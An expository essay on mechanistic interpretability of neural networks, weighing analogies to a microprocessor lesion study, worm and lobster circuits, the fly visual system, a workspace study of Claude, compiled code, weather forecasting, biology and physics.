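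They disabled the transistors one at a time by forcing each into its "on" state, then checked whether each of three games still drew its first frame. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, while another 200 each stopped two and 186 each stopped only one. The rest, a little under half, made no difference. Someone who interpreted these results like brain lesions in an animal might conclude that the 186 were specialised, and that the chip had a "Donkey Kong transistor".

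The chip has no transistors dedicated to a single game. Its transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding two bits, that any program can use. Suppose that, of the three games tested, only Donkey Kong used a certain instruction before its first frame. Damaging the circuitry for that instruction would stop only Donkey Kong among the three, but it would also stop any other game that used the instruction. The results for the 186 transistors correctly describe how disabling them affects the three games, but they are a poor guide to the effect on a fourth. Researchers who ablate parts of a language model on a few tasks may likewise get results that don't hold for other tasks. For example, Bayat Makou and colleagues found that edges which seemed specific to rare words also helped with common ones.

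Recording the chip's activity didn't help much either. Some transistors switched at rates that varied with the brightness of the last pixel displayed, although the researchers knew that these transistors were not directly related to it. When they summarised the activity of all the transistors with six components, some components matched the chip's clock and its read-write signal. Both signals are real, but nobody could learn from them how the chip computes.

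The study is evidence against particular methods, not against explaining a system by its parts. A microprocessor has an excellent explanation of that kind. Transistors form logic gates, gates form adders, and adders work with small stores called registers to carry out instructions. Jonas and Kording describe what would have worked better. They could have controlled the program so that the chip repeated a single operation while they disabled transistors, and they could have searched for an adder if they had known that processors contain them.

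Researchers who study language models choose every prompt, so they can come much closer to isolating one operation. They can also copy a variable from one run into another. On the chip, this would mean replacing the number in a register and checking whether the sum changed by the right amount. Jonas and Kording tried nothing like this, though they would probably have learned more about the register from it than from any of their 3,510 lesions.

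The chip is also an imperfect stand-in for a network. A small team designed the 6502 in modules, so results can be checked against a correct diagram, but a trained network has no designed modules and may not have any with clean boundaries. Parts of a network can also take over from each other, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small do, whereas more than half of the single-transistor lesions in the chip stopped at least one game. A network could therefore be harder to explain than the chip, even with much better methods. Small transformers with known circuits, such as the ones in *InterpBench*, are more like real networks than the chip is, so they are better for testing those methods.

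### What a wiring diagram leaves out

Biologists published a map of the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* in the mid-1980s, showing all 302 neurons and the synapses, or connections, between them. Guided by the map, they killed selected neurons with a laser and found which ones the worm needs in order to back away from a touch on the head or speed up after a touch on the tail. By 2013 they knew at least one function for more than 60% of the worm's neuron types.

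They knew much less about the connections. The neurons that sense a touch on the tail make 31 synapses with 11 classes of neuron. Only one of those classes is essential to the response, and just two chemical and two electrical synapses connect it to the sensory neurons. Someone guessing the route from synapse counts would probably have been wrong.

One set of connections can even support opposite behaviours. Certain sensory neurons in the worm respond to a pheromone. Their chemical synapses make the worm avoid it, while their electrical synapses encourage worms to gather, and the balance depends on circumstances. Neurons also release substances that spread beyond the synapse and change how other neurons behave, which a wiring diagram doesn't show. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* provides a draft map of one kind of this "wireless" signalling, which forms a dense network. In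 the circuit of about 27 neurons that moves a crab's stomach, such substances can alter every neuron and synapse, and many of the neurons switch between the circuit's two rhythms.

Different settings can also produce the same behaviour. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated one of the stomach rhythms with three model neurons and seven synapses. They tried five or six versions of each neuron and five or six strengths for each synapse, which gave

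5⁶ × 6⁴ = 20,250,000 circuits

In 452,516 of the circuits, or 2.2%, all 15 measured features of the rhythm fell within the range recorded from 99 lobsters. Some of these circuits produced nearly identical rhythms even though the strengths of their synapses differed between circuits by a factor of three or more. One synapse, however, was weak in almost all the circuits that worked, as it is in the animal.

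These simulations show what could produce the rhythm, but not how much real lobsters vary. In *Models wagging the dog*, Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues use their own experiments and models to critically examine the step from possible mechanisms to real variation. A later study of 100 versions of a similar model, *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, found that the rhythm survives changes to the connections better than changes to the neurons themselves, and a wiring diagram shows only the connections.

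Chen and colleagues found many subgraphs for one task in GPT-2 small. Their finding resembles the lobster result but raises a different problem, because all the subgraphs were in a single model, while a lobster has only one set of synapses at a time. The networks that Yip and colleagues trained from 151 different starting points would be a closer parallel, since most of them added numbers in much the same way with different weights.

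### When wiring was enough

Wiring was much more informative in the fruit fly. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) modelled the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion, using 45,669 neurons of 64 types connected as in maps of real flies. The maps don't show how quickly each type of neuron responds or how strong a single synapse is. The researchers assumed that neurons of the same type share these properties, which left only 734 unknown numbers for about 1.5 million connections. They set those numbers by training the model to estimate motion in video clips, without using recordings from flies.

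The researchers trained 50 versions of the model and compared the best ten with the findings of 26 earlier studies. Some neurons respond more strongly when light increases and others when it decreases. The median prediction of this preference was correct for all 32 cell types in which experimenters had established it. The models also correctly predicted that T4 and T5 cells detect the direction of motion and that the neurons feeding into them do not.

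Good predictions required both the wiring and training on the task. Models with the right wiring but random values for the unknown numbers still predicted the responses to light and dark, but did badly on the direction of motion. Trained models that specified which cell types connect, but not which individual cells, predicted activity poorly. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) relied on structure to predict that six other types of cell help the fly see shapes, and left that prediction for later experiments to test.

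The fly model succeeded partly because it was built from more than a list of connections. The researchers used other data to decide whether each connection excites or inhibits, and they knew that the circuit in the fly's eye detects motion. We also know that a language model is trained to predict the next token, but that task involves everything from grammar to addition, so knowing this helps us far less in working out what any one part does.

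In other ways, language models are much easier to study than flies. Anyone with a model's weights has the strength and sign of every connection, and no chemicals drift between the parts. Researchers can run the same prompt a thousand times, restore any earlier state exactly and change a single number. So the lesson from the worm applies to a circuit diagram of unlabelled heads, which leaves out most of this information, but not to the network itself. Attention does bring back a version of the worm's problem, because a head's attention weights depend on the prompt, and the same parameters can therefore send information along different routes for different inputs.

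The word "neuron" causes confusion too. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, argue that it led early researchers to treat a position in a list of activations as though it were an object like a cell. They cite an image classifier with a neuron that responds to both lipstick and wild boars, and an estimate that simulating one biological neuron can take 1,000 artificial ones.

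Neuroscientists had made a similar mistake about real neurons. Hu and colleagues describe how neuroscientists began with single cells that respond to faces, then turned to patterns across populations. In the prefrontal cortex, experimenters could decode the requirements of an animal's task from the population's activity, even after leaving out the neurons that responded selectively to those requirements. Interpretability researchers later moved in much the same way from studying neurons to studying directions and curves.

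### A global workspace in Claude

A bolder comparison with the brain appeared in July 2026. According to global neuronal workspace theory, most of the brain's processing is unconscious, and we are conscious of the small part that a widespread network of neurons makes available to the rest of the brain. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, claims that language models contain something with a similar function. The researchers introduced a method called the Jacobian lens, which identifies the representations a model is ready to put into words at each point in its processing, even if it never does. They call these representations the J-space.

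In Anthropic's example, once "France" is active in the J-space, Claude can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers prevented Claude from using the J-space, it still interacted normally but lost what Anthropic calls its "higher-order cognitive functions".

This account leads to predictions that a circuit for one task does not. If the J-space works like a shared notepad, replacing "France" with "Japan" should change the answers to all three questions. A circuit for naming capitals would give us no reason to expect the answer about currency to change too.

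Anthropic asked outside experts to comment on its report. Two of them, Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, are neuroscientists who developed the workspace theory with Jean-Pierre Changeux (Anthropic, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), Dehaene and Naccache explain that they had several rounds of discussion with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic while the report was still changing, partly in response to their questions. Their commentary is therefore unusually well informed, but it isn't an independent replication. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model and concludes that the work doesn't show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

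The structures differ in at least one important way. In the brain theory, distant areas keep information active by exciting each other in both directions. During a single pass through a transformer, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so information in the J-space can't be sustained this way. The model can only pass it on to later tokens. This difference doesn't count against the claim about function, which can be tested directly by blocking the J-space. But accepting that claim doesn't require accepting everything else neuroscientists believe about the brain's workspace.

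### Reading a network like compiled code

When a compiler turns a program into machine code, it usually discards the names of the variables. An engineer who wants to recover the program has to work out what each memory location holds. An instruction to add location 7 to location 12 means little until she knows that 7 holds a price and 12 holds a running total.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), Chris Olah compares understanding a neural network to understanding a computer program. The weights correspond to the machine code, the activations to the computer's memory, and the internal features to the variables. Variables let people understand a program without trying every input, and Olah thinks researchers need something similar for networks.

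The comparison with programs fits the line-break study well, because the researchers made little progress until they treated the character count and the line width as separate variables. The comparison is literally true of the transformers that *Tracr* produces, because a compiler generated their weights.

In ordinary networks, superposition weakens it. Each location in a computer's memory is separate, so writing to one leaves the others unchanged. Feature directions in a network can overlap. If two directions of length 1 have a cosine similarity of 0.1, writing the first with a strength of 5 also changes the reading of the second:

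5 × 0.1 = 0.5

A processor may use one register for different variables at different times, but it doesn't store several variables in the same bits at once. Redundancy also weakens the comparison. If an engineer deletes an instruction and the program still works, she can usually conclude that the program didn't need it for that run. She can't conclude the same about a deleted attention head if another head takes over.

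A network's variables can also differ from the ones a programmer would choose. A programmer would probably record whether an English noun is singular or plural as a variable with two values. Solinsky and Pakhomov used sparse autoencoders to find out how Pythia 70M represents this distinction. When they removed the plural features from a plural noun, the model followed it with a singular verb, and when they added those features to a singular noun, the model used a plural verb. The singular features had less effect. The model seems to mark plurals and treat the singular as the default, and two larger models gave similar results. Some of the features active on plural nouns did not affect the verb, so listing the active features would not have been enough to identify the variable.

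Solinsky and Pakhomov contrast correcting a language model with debugging a program. A programmer can often trace an error to the line that caused it, while developers usually deal with a language model's errors through more training or a different prompt. They compare these fixes to taking acetaminophen for flu, which relieves the symptoms without affecting the virus. Reverse engineering could in principle lead to better repairs, but only where the network has variables that researchers can separate. A compiled program had variables in its source code, but researchers have to establish case by case whether a network has any.

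### Forecasting without molecules

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) argues that part-by-part explanation is the wrong aim for large models. Meteorologists predict the weather using larger-scale quantities, such as pressure and temperature, rather than by tracking every molecule in the air. Hendrycks and Hiscott think AI researchers should likewise start with high-level patterns in a model's activity. They also doubt that anyone can compress an enormous model into an explanation short enough for a person to understand.

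Some of the evidence supports them. Attribution graphs give satisfying insight for only a minority of prompts, and sparse autoencoders have done worse than simpler methods in practical tests. If a model adds numbers using many separate heuristics, a complete explanation of how it adds may have to be long.

But meteorologists explain the weather by its parts. Forecasting programs divide the atmosphere into cells and calculate how the air in each one affects its neighbours. A forecaster might explain rain by describing how warm air rises over cold air. These explanations are mechanistic, though their parts are much larger than molecules. The Dallas graph also describes a few groups of features and leaves out nearly all of the model's individual weights. So the comparison with weather is a good argument against explaining everything at the smallest scale, which few researchers are trying to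 do, and a weaker one against looking for mechanisms.

Forecasters can ignore individual molecules because one molecule of nitrogen behaves like another, and their differences average out. The parts of a network are not interchangeable. An average over a whole MLP block, for example, would have hidden the 28 adding neurons that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B. A language model is also a program, so researchers can experiment on the system itself by rerunning it with one change. Meteorologists can rerun last Tuesday's weather without the cold front only in a simulation, which may be wrong.

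High-level patterns need testing too. If a researcher finds a direction that she believes represents honesty, her claim needs the same kind of evidence as the label "Texas", because the direction is also an internal feature. If the evidence supports her claim, the direction becomes one of the parts in a mechanistic explanation. Hu and colleagues cite work in which a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly constant across training and model size while the components that carried it out changed. In such cases the higher-level description is more stable, and researchers found it by studying the components.

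### Biology and physics

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, also think that complex AI systems call for a different approach from ordinary engineering, but they draw theirs from the life sciences. They object to a "divide-and-conquer" strategy, in which researchers develop separate explanation methods for separate situations. They want researchers to combine several strategies that biologists use, including looking for patterns, splitting a system into functions, locating the parts that perform them and testing those parts by experiment. The goal is to describe how the trained system works as a whole, so that people can anticipate what it will do in new situations.

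Kästner and Crook show why this matters with the example of CLIP, a model that learned to match images with text from the internet. If someone sticks a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. A saliency map could highlight the label, but it wouldn't explain why CLIP relied on the label instead of the fruit. Researchers who looked inside the model found neurons that respond both to pictures and to text, which makes it easy to predict that written labels will mislead the model about other objects too. Kästner and Crook point out that ordinary reliability tests would not have revealed the problem, which could be dangerous in a system that scans luggage for weapons.

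This is good evidence that studying a model's parts can help people predict its failures, but it concerns one kind of neuron and one kind of mistake, so it is much weaker evidence that anyone can describe the organisation of a whole model. Kästner and Crook accept that their approach may take far more time and labour than applying existing methods. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2026) describes a similar strategy in three steps: decomposition, localisation and recomposition. Recomposition, which means putting the parts back together to account for the whole, has produced the least so far for large models.

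Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, look to physics instead. They want a theory of how networks learn, which they call learning mechanics. Training changes the weights in small steps, and in the simplest case each step is

new weights = old weights − η × (gradient of the loss)

where η sets the size of the step. Simon and colleagues compare the gradient to a force, and the end of training to an object coming to rest at the bottom of a valley. Learning mechanics would mostly predict overall quantities, such as how a network's error falls as it gets larger.

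They are optimistic because, although training is complex, researchers can record every weight and gradient. They also prefer accurate predictions of average behaviour to guarantees about the worst case, unlike researchers who try to prove that a network is accurate. This makes sense for a theory of training, but people checking a model for rare, dangerous flaws may care more about the worst case.

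Simon and colleagues expect their theory of learning to work alongside mechanistic interpretability, as physics does alongside biology. We would use the two to answer different what-if questions. With their theory, we might predict how a network would have turned out with more data or a different step size. Morwani and colleagues' theorem about waves in modular addition already does something like this for one task. But we couldn't use such a theory by itself to predict that Claude 3.5 Haiku will answer "Sacramento" when researchers replace Texas with California.

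Laws of learning could be accurate long before anyone knew what the parts of a trained network do, much as Hodgkin and Huxley's equations were accurate before anyone discovered ion channels. Simon and colleagues expect these laws to break down for many small or handcrafted networks. So far, those are the networks that researchers have explained most completely in terms of their parts.
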